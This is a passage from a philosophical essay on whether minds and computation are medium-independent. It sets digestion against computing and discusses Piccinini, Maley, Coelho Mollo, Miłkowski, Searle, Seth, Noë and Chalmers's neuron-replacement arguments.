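The stronger requirement is also needed to rule out digestion. Lactase splits lactose containing carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon, almost as readily as ordinary lactose, so it is insensitive to some of lactose's properties. If that were enough for medium independence, lactase might qualify along with the lock. Maley says only that specific chemical reactions are probably exceptions. The requirement about inputs removes the doubt, because lactose with heavier carbon is still lactose.

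Maley's own solution is that a system computes only if it processes representations. Differential gears in a car's axle let the wheels turn at different speeds. In a mechanical computer, the same gears add two numbers, because their rotations represent numbers. On this view, the car's gears don't compute, and digestion isn't computation either, since a lactose molecule in the gut doesn't represent anything.

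### Coelho Mollo's puzzle about function

Piccinini says that a computing system must have the function of computing, and that computing doesn't depend on what the system's parts are made of. Coelho Mollo, who defends a version of the account, points out that these claims seem to conflict.

On one of the two main theories of function, an organ's function is whatever it does that helps the organism reach goals such as survival. On the other, it is whatever earlier organs of that type did that explains why organisms still have them. On either theory, hearts are for pumping because of their effect on blood, an effect that depends on muscle and valves. If functions always come from such physical effects, it is hard to see how anything could have the function of processing mere differences.

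If we loosen the idea and say that a system computes when its function is to transform some physical quantity in a regular way, then thermometers and cell membranes compute. If we instead tie each function to a particular quantity, such as voltage in silicon, then the electrical gate and the water gate could never carry out the same computation. If we drop functions, it is difficult to explain why a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has made a mistake, since it is only doing what its circuits cause it to do.

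According to Coelho Mollo, a manufactured computer gets its function from its engineers' plan. They first plan the gates and memory without specifying any material, then choose materials that can implement the plan.

Nobody designed the brain, so here he relies on a form of functionalism drawn from Chalmers, which he takes to mean that a system is cognitive because of the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, whatever they are made of. This is stronger than saying that causal roles define mental states. If it is true, a brain of different material with the same pattern would have helped our ancestors just as much, and the pattern is what gives the brain its function. He contrasts the brain with the gut. We can usefully divide the gut's work into taking in food, breaking it up, moving it along, absorbing it and expelling the rest, but each stage needs parts that can deal with actual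 food. He calls digestive systems "functional, but not computational".

Coelho Mollo makes an exception for differences in speed and size, which may be bigger than it sounds. An antelope with a brain made of water valves would keep the pattern but think too slowly to escape a lion. More seriously, his solution assumes that minds depend on pattern and not on material. It may show that Piccinini's definition is consistent, but it can't be used against someone who thinks that minds are like digestion, because that person rejects the assumption.

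### Two meanings of "medium-independent"

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "medium independence". In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams argues that Haugeland and Piccinini use it to mean different things.

Haugeland applied the term "medium independence" to formal descriptions. The rules of chess allow pieces of any material, so people could play with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops, but in billiards the size, shape and texture of the equipment affect the game. Piccinini applies the term to physical mechanisms described without some of the details of their material. Williams connects Haugeland's sense with the question of when a physical system carries out a given formal computation, and Piccinini's with the question of which physical systems compute at all.

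One can accept medium independence in one sense and reject it in the other. Maley has argued that in a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with rotating parts, the sizes and positions of the parts represent quantities, so a description of the computation can't leave them out. Someone who agrees with him can still hold that digital computers carry out formal descriptions that mention no material.

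The equation for the breakdown of protein by pepsin, P(t) = P₀e^(−kt), is medium-independent in Haugeland's sense. It also describes charge leaking from a capacitor, and any computer can solve it. Digestion itself is not medium-independent at any level of abstraction. An account of the stomach that keeps the equation but leaves out the protein would apply just as well to a capacitor.

### Miłkowski on substrate neutrality

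Defenders of computational views of the mind often appeal to multiple realisability. In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski thinks they should stop. His main example is a pair of early IBM computers, the 709 and its successor, the 7090. The 709 used vacuum tubes. The 7090 used transistors, was about half the size, consumed 70% less power and ran six times as fast. The two had the same logical diagram and could run the same programs.

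Miłkowski denies that this is a case of one computation with two realisers, although it looks like a perfect one. He considers five ways to describe what the machines have in common, including the mathematical functions they compute, the steps they go through and their connections to printers and card readers. He argues that in most of these descriptions, the difference between tubes and transistors matters no more than the number of threads on a corkscrew, so the machines count as the same kind of hardware. If we include speed, the machines differ in what they can do, so there is no single capacity that both realise.

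One could object that a tube controls a current through a vacuum and a transistor controls one through a solid, arguably as large a difference as that between trypsin and pepsin. But Miłkowski's advice doesn't depend on the example. He recommends calling computation *substrate-neutral*, meaning that certain physical changes leave its organisation unchanged. This avoids disputes about when two realisers count as different, but it gives up an argument that many philosophers wanted from multiple realisability, that psychology can't be reduced to a more basic science.

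Substrate neutrality alone, however, can't separate computing from digesting. Miłkowski says that even corkscrews have some substrate neutrality, since they can be made of any material that is stiff enough. By the same reasoning, pepsin has some too, since it works with either the pig's chain of amino acids or the human one. To exclude digestion, we have to add that a computation's inputs and outputs can also be made of different materials.

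In a later commentary, *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Miłkowski goes further and calls the requirement of medium independence redundant. He argues that we can describe even an explosive chemical reaction by its degrees of freedom, so computation isn't special in this respect. But such a description still concerns particular molecules, and a bank of water tanks with the same number of degrees of freedom wouldn't explode.

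### Applying the test to a brain

To apply the substitution test to a mind, we would first have to agree on what must stay the same. This is easy with lactase, because the reaction must still produce glucose and galactose. With a pain or a thought, people disagree about what must stay the same. If being in pain partly consists in a particular chemical acting on particular cells, replacing them could remove the pain, as replacing lactose removes the sugar. If pain consists only in a pattern of differences, it will survive the change, as the AND gate does. Piccinini's definition is compatible with either answer.

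The digestion analogy doesn't settle whether brains compute. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have argued that they do, because the rate and timing of nerve pulses look much the same whether the stimulus is light, sound or touch, and because silicon circuits can produce the same pulses. Maley replies that the similarity concerns what causes the pulses, not the rule that neurons follow. He says the silicon copies show only that the pulses are multiply realisable, as corkscrews are, even though corkscrews don't compute. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024), observes that a medium-independent system needs a sharp division between the properties that carry its code and those that don't. Digital circuits have this division because engineers built them so that only two ranges of voltage matter to the code.

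Even if brains compute, they also do other things, such as releasing hormones. Showing that computing is all there is to having a mind would therefore take a further argument.

*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* points out that nobody has shown that the chemicals carrying signals between neurons aren't vehicles of the brain's computing, and aims to provide evidence that some of them are. If so, then either some of what the brain does in thinking isn't computation, or the brain doesn't literally compute, or some computation depends on its medium. In the last case, a brain could be a computer and still need its chemistry as much as the gut does.

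## Searle's view: the mind is a biological process like digestion

People compared thinking with digestion long before anyone could simulate either. In 1802 the French physician Pierre Cabanis published *Rapports du physique et du moral de l'homme*, a book on how the body shapes the mind. He wrote that the brain produces thought as the stomach and intestines digest food. He argued that we conclude the stomach changes food because food enters with one set of qualities and leaves with another. Similarly, impressions from the senses reach the brain separate and disconnected, and the brain sends them out as ideas, in speech, writing and gestures. Cabanis concluded that the brain in a sense digests impressions and secretes thought.

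Cabanis wanted physicians to study thinking like any other bodily function. He expected critics to object that nobody knew how the brain produced ideas, and he replied that the workings of the stomach were just as obscure. He was nearly right. Experimenters had shown that gastric juice dissolves meat outside the body, but Theodor Schwann didn't identify pepsin until 1836. So Cabanis was comparing two organs that he knew mostly by what went in and what came out. Someone who believes that computers can think could accept nearly all of this, because a computer also takes in signals and sends out something different. Searle's use of the comparison, however, depends on the process that turns the input into the output.

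### From milk to pizza

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against strong AI, his term for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His main argument, now known as the Chinese room, doesn't rely on biology. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which ones to hand out in response. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the writing as a story with questions about it, and his responses as the answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he would understand nothing. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

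Searle says the brain produces *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. At the end of the article, he says he thinks intentionality is as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry "as lactation, photosynthesis, or any other biological phenomena". Nobody expects a simulation of lactation or photosynthesis to produce milk or sugar, and he makes the same point about a simulated fire, which won't burn down the neighbourhood.

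The article does mention the stomach, but as something that runs programs. Researchers at Berkeley had told Searle that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also thought this "systems reply" implied that too many things have minds. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, he argued, then stomachs would understand, because "there is a level of description at which my stomach does information processing".

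Neither answer is as strong as Searle thought. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, complained that Searle was attacking a claim nobody had made, that the bits of paper give the man's brain new powers. The actual claim was that the whole system has powers that the man lacks. Guts are like this too, since no single enzyme molecule can feed a baby. And the stomach example needs a very loose idea of what it is to run a program. On Piccinini's account a stomach doesn't compute at all, because its input has to be food, so someone who accepts both that account and the systems reply has no reason to think that stomachs understand. (Searle later argued that what a thing computes always depends on an observer, which is a separate dispute.)

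The journal printed the article with comments from 27 researchers and Searle's replies. Dennett commented that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle replied that this was as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." His point was about which part of a person does the understanding, not about simulation.

Ten years later, in *Scientific American*, Searle used pizza again to make a different point. He argued that a simulation of burning petrol won't run a car and a simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, so we should expect no more from a simulation of the brain. He repeated the example in an interview with Almond (2009), who asked whether a simulated brain would be conscious if it copied a real one down to the molecules or atoms. Searle said the level of detail makes no difference. Even if we simulated the digestion of pizza down to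 the sub-atomic particles, he said, nobody would buy a pizza and "stuff it into the computer".

Digestion is a better analogy for Searle's view than lactation, which yields a liquid. Dennett had titled his comment on Searle's 1980 article "The milk of human intentionality" to suggest that Searle thought of intentionality as something the brain secretes. Searle replied that he didn't think it was a fluid, and that he was talking about states, processes and events. Digestion is a process, so it is less likely to make intentionality sound like a fluid.

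### How an organ's processes produce consciousness

Searle calls his position *biological naturalism*. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he says that mental events are "as much part of our biological natural history as digestion". This is a claim about how minds and brains are related, apart from any question about computers. Searle holds that processes in the brain cause conscious states, and that those states are also features of the brain. He called this a "rather simple solution" to the mind-body problem, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes.

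Searle holds that the mind is both an effect of the brain and a feature of it. This can seem odd because causes and effects are usually separate, like a dropped match and the forest fire that follows. Digestion makes the idea less odd, since the stomach digests because enzyme molecules cut bonds, and nothing more is needed. Searle's other standard example is water, which is liquid because of the way its molecules slide past one another, although no single molecule is liquid.

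Both examples leave out what is hard to explain about consciousness. Once we know which bonds the enzymes cut and that an organism absorbs the products, we have nothing more to learn about whether it is digesting. Searle thinks pain is different because it exists only for whoever feels it, so a complete description of the neurons from outside would leave out the feeling. Digestion has no subjective side. It can show how a process in an organ could consist entirely of what its molecules do, but Searle needs an example of chemistry that produces a point of view, which only brains provide.

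Minds are also harder to count than stomachs. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and his experiments suggest that one brain may sometimes support two centres of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that saying a brain creates consciousness doesn't settle whose consciousness it is.

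A computational functionalist can agree with Searle that brain processes cause pain and that pain is a feature of the brain, but still reject what he says about simulation. The functionalist can hold that brain processes cause pain by carrying out a computation.

### Minds made of other materials

Searle never said that only brains can have minds, although many critics have accused him of prejudice in favour of biological matter. He said that anything that produces a mind must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain", and he meant this as a trivial point. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he compares it with saying that if a petrol engine drives a car at 75 miles per hour, a diesel engine that does the same must be at least as powerful.

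Searle allowed in 1980 that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to the question of whether a substance chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only experiments can answer. (The answer is partly yes, since some microbes capture light energy with a pigment related to the one in the human eye, though they don't use it to make sugar.) In 2004 he wrote that once we know how the brain produces consciousness, we might build a conscious machine, as we have built artificial hearts.

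Searle was less careful in the interview with Almond. He asked whether a machine with no biological parts could think, and answered that there is "no obstacle whatever in principle", because human beings are machines and they think. This conclusion doesn't follow, since human beings are made entirely of biological parts. His earlier remarks about Martians and other chemistries are a better guide to his view.

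Searle doesn't say which powers he means by "causal powers equal to those of the brain". Some are presumably irrelevant to having a mind, since a Martian's brain needn't bleed or go bad in the heat as ours can. We can point to the pocket and the glutamate in lactase because we know what the reaction has to achieve, but Searle admits that he has no similar account of what in the brain produces understanding. The psychologist John Marshall, another of the 1980 commentators, asked how he would recognise a silicon mind without some abstract description of what it had in common with a human one. Boden made a related complaint in 1988. She argued that, insofar as we understand what neurons do for the mind, we understand how they carry information, and their biochemistry matters because it lets them do that.

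Marshall's question has an answer, at least in outline. Trypsin and subtilisin share a mechanism that we can describe without mentioning their ancestry or most of their structure. The description is still chemical, because it involves an oxygen atom attacking a carbon atom. A human brain and a Martian brain could share something similar. Boden's complaint is more serious. If Searle is right, some property of neurons should matter to thinking and have nothing to do with carrying information, but in 1980 he couldn't name one.

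Haugeland, who also commented on the 1980 article, tried to show that no such property could matter. He imagined coating every neuron of a Chinese speaker so that it no longer responded to the chemicals from its neighbours. A tiny demon watches, works out which neurons would have fired, and sets them off by hand. The speaker keeps talking as before. Haugeland thought it absurd to say that she no longer understood Chinese, even though the chemicals had stopped affecting her neurons.

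If a demon in the gut of someone without lactase found each lactose molecule and snapped its bond with tiny tweezers, the lactose would really break down and the person would absorb glucose. So a demon can replace an enzyme as long as it does to the sugar what the enzyme would have done. Haugeland's demon likewise acts on real neurons and makes them fire. His case suggests that signals between neurons needn't be chemical, which Searle could accept, but it doesn't show that a record of which neurons would have fired could replace the neurons themselves.

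### What the pizza example refutes

In 1980 Searle asked why anyone would suppose that a computer simulation of understanding "actually understood anything", when simulated fires burn nothing. This is a good objection to the view that simulating a process always produces it, but computational functionalists need to claim this only about minds.

The computer scientist Robert Wilensky said so at once, in his comment on the article. A simulation keeps some properties of the original and loses others. If Wilensky simulated a storm in a laboratory by spraying water through a hose, anyone in the way would get wet. A computer simulation keeps the original's logical structure. He argued that a computer simulation of understanding won't understand anything if understanding is a physical process like rain or digestion, but will if understanding is essentially a logical or symbolic activity. We can't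 tell which it is from Searle's examples, because they are all physical processes. Chalmers gives a more detailed version of this reply, in which minds depend on causal organisation and digestion doesn't.

Searle thought that people make an exception for minds because they are dualists without realising it. In Descartes's dualism, the mind is a different substance from the body. Searle accused believers in strong AI of replacing Descartes's soul with a program, since they too think the mind has no essential connection with the brain. In the interview with Almond, he called their view "profoundly anti-scientific" because it doesn't treat thinking as a biological phenomenon like any other.

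The accusation is clever but unconvincing. An adding machine can be made of many materials, and accepting that doesn't require believing in immaterial sums. A program needs a physical machine to run on, though not a particular kind. Insisting that thinking is biological doesn't help either, because pumping blood is also biological and a plastic pump can do it, as Searle's own remark about artificial hearts implies.

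### Sums and chess

The usual counterexamples to Searle's argument are arithmetic and chess, since simulating them produces real sums and real games. Perhaps simulating thinking also produces real thinking.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had already described a chess-playing version of Searle's room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote a chess program in 1948 for a "paper machine", a person following written instructions. The person needn't know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves. Suppose Searle follows these instructions in his room and slips "N-KB3" under the door, and someone outside moves the knight accordingly and later loses. A game of chess has taken place, although Searle doesn't know it.

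The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle in 1985 that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding by using them. This seems too strict. If a shopkeeper's till gives the wrong total, we say the till added wrongly, and we have it repaired. Searle conceded that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", but denied that it has any idea what its numerals mean.

Both sides can therefore use chess and sums as examples. A program can really do them, but so can someone who doesn't understand them, since Searle can win at chess in his room without having heard of the game. To get from chess to minds, a computational functionalist has to say that understanding is more like playing chess than like knowing that you are playing it. Searle rejects this because of the Chinese room, and the pizza example gives him no further reason to.

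Searle anticipated the objection in 1980. He wrote that people think computers have a special relation to minds because both process information and rainstorms don't. He replied with a dilemma. If processing information involves knowing what the information means, as it does when a person reads a story, then computers don't do it. If it doesn't, then computers do it, but so do stomachs and rainstorms. The second half is weak for the same reason as his earlier remark about stomachs, since a rainstorm needs water just as a stomach needs food. The first half is stronger, but it just restates the conclusion of the Chinese room argument.

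### What a symbol leaves out

Searle's supporters have a better answer to the examples of arithmetic and chess. Both activities end in symbols, and it doesn't matter what the symbols are made of. A chess move is the same whether the player posts it or shouts it across the room. But if someone with toothache writes "it hurts" on a card and posts it to a friend, neither the card nor the friend feels the pain. If consciousness isn't a symbol that a system produces, then the fact that computers produce real sums and chess moves is no reason to expect them to feel real pain.

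A computational functionalist can reply that pain is the processing itself, not an output, just as a chess program's search through possible moves goes on whether or not it prints anything. This reply seems fair, but a supporter of Searle can still make the smaller, useful point that we can't check for consciousness the way we check a sum by looking at the answer, or digestion by testing milk for glucose. Almond put it to Searle that a simulated brain might beg not to be switched off, and Searle replied that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being without having any mental life. If he is right, the simulated brain's behaviour could not prove that it was conscious or that it wasn't, so we have no test for minds like the one that makes the pizza example so clear.

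Brains also do things that have nothing to do with symbols. One is taking part in lactation, which Searle used as an example of something no program can do. When a baby suckles, nerve signals reach the mother's hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and cells there release the hormone oxytocin into her blood. The oxytocin makes the tissue around the milk glands contract, and milk flows. A simulated hypothalamus could get the timing and dose exactly right, but it would release no oxytocin, so the baby would get no milk.

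This proves that a program can't do everything a brain does. But that matters for minds only if consciousness needs something the program can't do, and it doesn't seem to need the hormones a brain releases into the blood. The hypothalamus also makes vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Some people stop making it after an injury or a tumour and can pass more than ten litres of urine a day. They take a synthetic version as a tablet or spray, and they are as conscious as anyone else. Similarly, a ventilator can take over a patient's breathing while the patient stays awake. Consciousness may still depend on hormones that act inside the brain, or on the brain's work of keeping track of the body.

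### Seth's argument from life

In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism", Seth proposes a reason why regulating the body might matter. The paper appeared in 2025 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that had published Searle's article. Seth takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle but argues for his view differently.

Seth starts with the theory that the brain perceives by prediction. On this theory, the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the eyes and ears, and corrects its guesses when the signals don't fit. It makes similar guesses about signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry. These guesses help the brain keep the body's temperature, oxygen and sugar within the range the organism can survive, rather than find out where things are. Seth suggests that emotions, and a basic feeling of being alive,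 come from this sort of prediction.

So far, a program could do the same by predicting the state of a robot's battery and sending the robot to recharge. Grey Walter's tortoises went to recharge without any program. Seth's argument needs the further step that regulation in an animal extends below the level of organs to individual cells. Every neuron has to keep itself alive by taking in energy and replacing its own parts, so the brain's predictions help preserve the cells that make them, whereas a computer chip doesn't rebuild itself as it runs. Seth adds that brains have no clean division between software and hardware, because a neuron's activity changes the neuron.

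Seth's view goes further than Searle's by offering a candidate for the causal powers that Searle left unspecified: metabolism, in the strict sense in which Boden denied that computer programs have it. Seth's view is also narrower. Suppose that engineers built a brain from lifeless parts that matched the chemistry of neurons but never repaired themselves, so technicians replaced each part as it wore out. Searle could accept that such a brain might be conscious, but Seth would have to doubt it unless the brain was in some sense alive.

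Searle's conclusion is also stronger than Seth's. Searle told Almond that he had "proved" that computation isn't sufficient for thinking. Seth concludes only that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories and becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so he can accept that a computer can solve problems or use language well without inferring that it feels anything.

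The weak point in Seth's argument is the step from regulation to metabolism. Metabolism keeps neurons alive, but it also keeps liver cells alive, and livers aren't conscious as far as anyone knows. Seth can say that metabolism is necessary but not sufficient. He then needs evidence that it contributes more to consciousness than keeping the brain working, because a power station keeps a computer working without being part of the computation.

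Digestion doesn't help Searle here. It depends on chemistry, but the enzymes work just as well in a flask or in washing powder as in a living thing. If minds were like digestion in this respect, they would depend on having the right molecules in the right arrangement, and a lifeless machine might have them.

### Noë: dancing rather than digesting

The philosopher Alva Noë shares Searle's doubts about computers but thinks digestion is the wrong comparison. In his 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, he argues that consciousness is more like dancing. Digestion happens inside us without our doing anything, whereas dancing is something a person does with a floor, music and perhaps a partner. We wouldn't find the dance by looking inside the dancer's muscles, and Noë argues that we won't find consciousness by looking only inside the brain, because it arises from the way a whole animal interacts with its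 surroundings.

One of Noë's examples comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. When the ferrets grew up, they responded to light processed there as something they saw, not something they heard. Noë infers that an experience is visual because of its connection with eyes, movement and visible things, not because of a special property of the brain's visual area.

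The ferret experiment shows that one area of the brain can take on another's work. But the two areas contain much the same kinds of cell and the same chemicals, so it doesn't show whether cells and chemicals matter. Dreams are a difficulty for Noë, since a sleeper lying still in a dark room can have vivid experiences. He replies that dreams are less stable and detailed than waking perception, and that the dreamer has spent years dealing with the world. That may be true, but those dealings are in the past, and the dream itself still seems to happen without any active engagement with the surroundings.

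He also makes digestion sound more private than it is, since spiders and fungi digest their food outside their bodies.

Noë's comparison is a stronger objection to Searle's claim that consciousness is a feature of the brain than to his claim about programs, since simulating a waltz is still not dancing one. But if consciousness is like dancing, a computer might have a better chance of being conscious if it had a body. Searle considered this suggestion in 1980, when researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. He added that the proposal gives up strong AI anyway, because it requires more than manipulating symbols. Noë could agree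 with that last point and still object that Searle should look for understanding in the robot rather than in the man inside it, because the robot is what dances.

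## Chalmers's view: minds depend on causal organisation and digestion does not

Wilensky's reply to Searle raises the question of which things need only the logical structure that a computer simulation preserves. Chalmers tries to answer it with a theory of when a physical object carries out a computation. He argues that any object carrying out the right computation will share a brain's pattern of cause and effect, and that this pattern is enough for a mind, although no such pattern is enough for digestion.

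### Lactase as an automaton

Chalmers says that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. To check this, we sort the system's physical states into groups and pair each group with one state of the computation. If the computation goes from state A to state B, any physical state in A's group must reliably cause one in B's group.

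The simplest computations of this sort are *finite-state automata*. A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of inputs, internal states and outputs. For each combination of state and input, a rule gives the next state and the output.

With a little simplification, one active site of lactase fits this description. The site can be free, bound to lactose, or releasing products. In the last state, the glucose has left but the galactose has not. The input at each step is whether a lactose molecule reaches the site. Water is always present in the gut, so the automaton doesn't need to include it.

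| State | Does lactose arrive? | Next state | Output | On a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | Free | None | 00 stays 00 |
| Free | Yes | Bound to lactose | None | 00 becomes 01 |
| Bound to lactose | Either | Releasing products | Glucose | 01 becomes 10, glucose wire on |
| Releasing products | Either | Free | Galactose | 10 becomes 00, galactose wire on |

The last column describes a chip that can be built from a few logic gates, with two memory cells each holding a 0 or a 1. One input wire stands for the arrival of lactose, and two output wires stand for the release of glucose and galactose. At each step, the first cell takes the second cell's old value. The second cell becomes 1 only if both cells were 0 and the input wire is on. The glucose wire comes on if the second cell was 1, and the galactose wire comes on if the first cell was 1.

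While the input wire stays on, the chip goes from 00 to 01 to 10 and back to 00, and signals one glucose and one galactose every three steps. If someone turns the input off, the chip finishes its cycle and stays at 00, like an enzyme that has run out of lactose. Every line of the table is true of both the enzyme and the chip, so both implement the automaton. But if we seal the chip in plastic and drop it into a glass of milk, it won't split any lactose.

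(Real lactase is less tidy. It sometimes lets go of a lactose molecule without cutting it, and the stages vary in length. Chalmers says that simple changes to the definition cover automata whose next state is a matter of chance.)

The word "reliably" in the definition means that the states must correspond in what would happen as well as in what does happen. A traffic light on a timer goes from green to amber to red and back to green. If we paired green with "free", amber with "bound to lactose" and red with "releasing products", the light's changes would match those of an enzyme surrounded by lactose. The light wouldn't implement the automaton, though, because an enzyme would stay free if no lactose arrived, and nothing about the light corresponds to that. Chalmers uses this requirement to answer the objection that a wall implements any program we like, which is part of the separate dispute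 over whether computation depends on an observer.

An automaton with a single label for its whole state is too crude to describe a brain, or even a patch of gut. A thousand active sites with three states each have 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and a single label for each combination wouldn't show that there are a thousand separate sites. Chalmers therefore uses *combinatorial-state automata*, which list the state of each part separately. To implement one, a system normally needs a distinct physical region for each part, and those regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. In a brain the parts would probably be neurons, or something larger if a coarser description is enough to explain behaviour.

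Such an automaton describes a system's *causal organisation*, which Chalmers also calls its causal topology: the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. On his view, a computation is an abstract specification of causal organisation, and a physical system that implements the computation has that organisation. He also uses this to answer Searle's complaint that programs are only symbols. A program on a page doesn't do anything, but in a running computer one voltage changes another, much as one neuron sets off another.

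### Digestion implements a computation too

Chalmers agrees that digestion implements some computation, since every physical system does, and this may make it seem empty to say that a brain implements one. But the computation isn't what makes the process digestion, because the chip in the milk implements the same computation and digests nothing. Piccinini defines computation more narrowly and says that stomachs don't compute at all.

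Chalmers's claim about minds is much stronger than the claim that brains implement computations. He holds that anything that implements certain computations has a mind because it implements them. If this were false, he says, thinking would have the same computational status as digestion. His disagreement with Searle is therefore quite narrow. Both accept that a computer could in principle match the steps by which a brain works, but they disagree about whether matching those steps is enough for a mind.

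Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves the system's causal organisation. Such changes include moving the system, stretching or shrinking it, replacing small parts with others that do the same local job, and replacing the links between parts, for example by swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

Most properties are lost under at least one of these changes. An aeroplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even if its parts still affect one another as before. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if we squash it into a ball or fill it with peanut butter. Digestion can continue after a move, but not after its parts are replaced with metal. An AND gate remains an AND gate under every change on the list, so the gate made of water tanks is as good an AND gate as the electrical one.

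If a property is an organisational invariant, a computer model with the right organisation really has it, and Chalmers says that the model *replicates* the property. The model only simulates other properties. The lactase chip replicates the three-stage cycle but only simulates the splitting of sugar.

Chalmers points out that the idea of a mind isn't tied to a material in the obvious way that the idea of a hurricane is tied to air. This removes one objection to treating minds as organisational invariants, but it gives no positive reason to do so, because a thing can require a material that our idea of it leaves out. For example, people had an idea of water before they discovered that water requires hydrogen.

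A practical worry is that neurons vary smoothly, while the automata have a limited number of states. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so no mental process can depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. A model that rounds off the figures won't predict exactly what a person does on a given day, but it can do what the person might have done if the noise had been slightly different. (Whether a chip could match everything else a neuron does is a further question.)

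### What thinking does and how it feels

Chalmers divides mental properties into two kinds and argues separately for each. Psychological properties, such as learning and belief, concern what a mind does. Phenomenal properties, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, concern how a mental state feels to the person who has it.

Chalmers's account of psychological properties relies on functionalism as defended by the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis. Suppose you remember that your keys are in the drawer. Seeing them there caused the memory, and the memory causes you to go to the drawer when you want to leave the house. If remembering is just having a state with such causes and effects, then a system with the same pattern of interacting states remembers too, whatever its parts are made of.

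Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the outside world. If you know there is milk in the fridge and someone drinks it without telling you, you no longer know it, although nothing in your brain has changed. On some accounts, what you believe also depends on your surroundings. So causal organisation can't guarantee knowledge, or every kind of belief. Chalmers thinks this doesn't weaken his view, because the brain can't guarantee them either, and the right organisation still supplies whatever the brain contributes.

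The argument has a larger gap than this exception. Lactase has a causal role too, and the chip doesn't fill it. So Chalmers needs the roles of psychological states to be specified by the causal pattern alone, without mention of any particular substance. This is plausible for a memory of where the keys are, but less obvious for hunger, which hormones help to cause and which prepares the gut for food.

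Phenomenal properties need a different argument, because Chalmers doesn't think that causal roles define them. He finds it conceivable that something could have a brain's organisation and feel nothing, but he claims that the laws of nature rule this out, as they rule out a stone that falls upwards. He is therefore not a functionalist about experience in the usual sense, though he agrees with computational functionalists that the right computation is enough for experience.

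### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives two versions of the argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Both versions start with a surgeon gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips.

The first chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same signals in response. When the surgeon replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips no longer need chemicals to communicate, so a wire can connect them. As more chips go in, the chemistry remains only at the edges of the silicon region, and in the end it plays no essential part in the brain. The brain stays connected to a body throughout, and the person behaves as before.

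The same procedure would fail in the gut almost at once. Amylase breaks starch down into pieces that include maltose, and another enzyme splits the maltose into glucose. An engineer might replace each enzyme with a device that does the same conversion. But if the engineer then replaced the maltose with a signal on a wire, the second device would have nothing to make glucose from. The gut has to process the food itself, while a neuron mostly passes on a signal, and a signal can move from one material to another. This difference supports Chalmers as far as behaviour is concerned, but it doesn't settle whether an experience would also survive a change of material.

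In the first version of the argument, the person has a bad headache and is watching a basketball game with a roaring crowd and bright red and yellow uniforms. If the brain made entirely of chips has no experience, then experience must disappear at some point as chips replace the neurons. Chalmers thinks it would be bizarre for all of it to disappear when a single neuron is replaced, so it would have to fade. Halfway through, the person, whom he calls Joe, would see pale pink and feel only a twinge, while insisting that the red was vivid and the headache terrible. Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he was feeling. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, so he concludes that experience would not fade.

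This does not rule out a silicon brain that has different experiences, such as seeing blue where a neural brain would see red. The second version, "dancing qualia", also addresses that possibility.

1. Suppose that two brains with the same organisation, one of neurons and one of chips, can have different experiences. Both people look at a red apple, and the first sees red while the second sees blue.
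2. In principle, a surgeon could turn the first brain into the second in small stages, by replacing neurons with chips that do the same job.
3. Ten stages of a tenth each can't lead from red to blue without a noticeable jump. So there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but differ noticeably in experience.
4. The surgeon could give the first of these brains a spare circuit, a copy of the part in which the second brain differs from it, and a switch between the old circuit and the spare. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience.
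5. The flip leaves the brain's organisation unchanged, so the person would say, do and judge just what they would have without it. They would notice nothing.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change.

Since (5) and (6) conflict, Chalmers rejects the supposition in (1). The argument gets its name because flipping the switch back and forth would make red and blue "dance" before the person's eyes.

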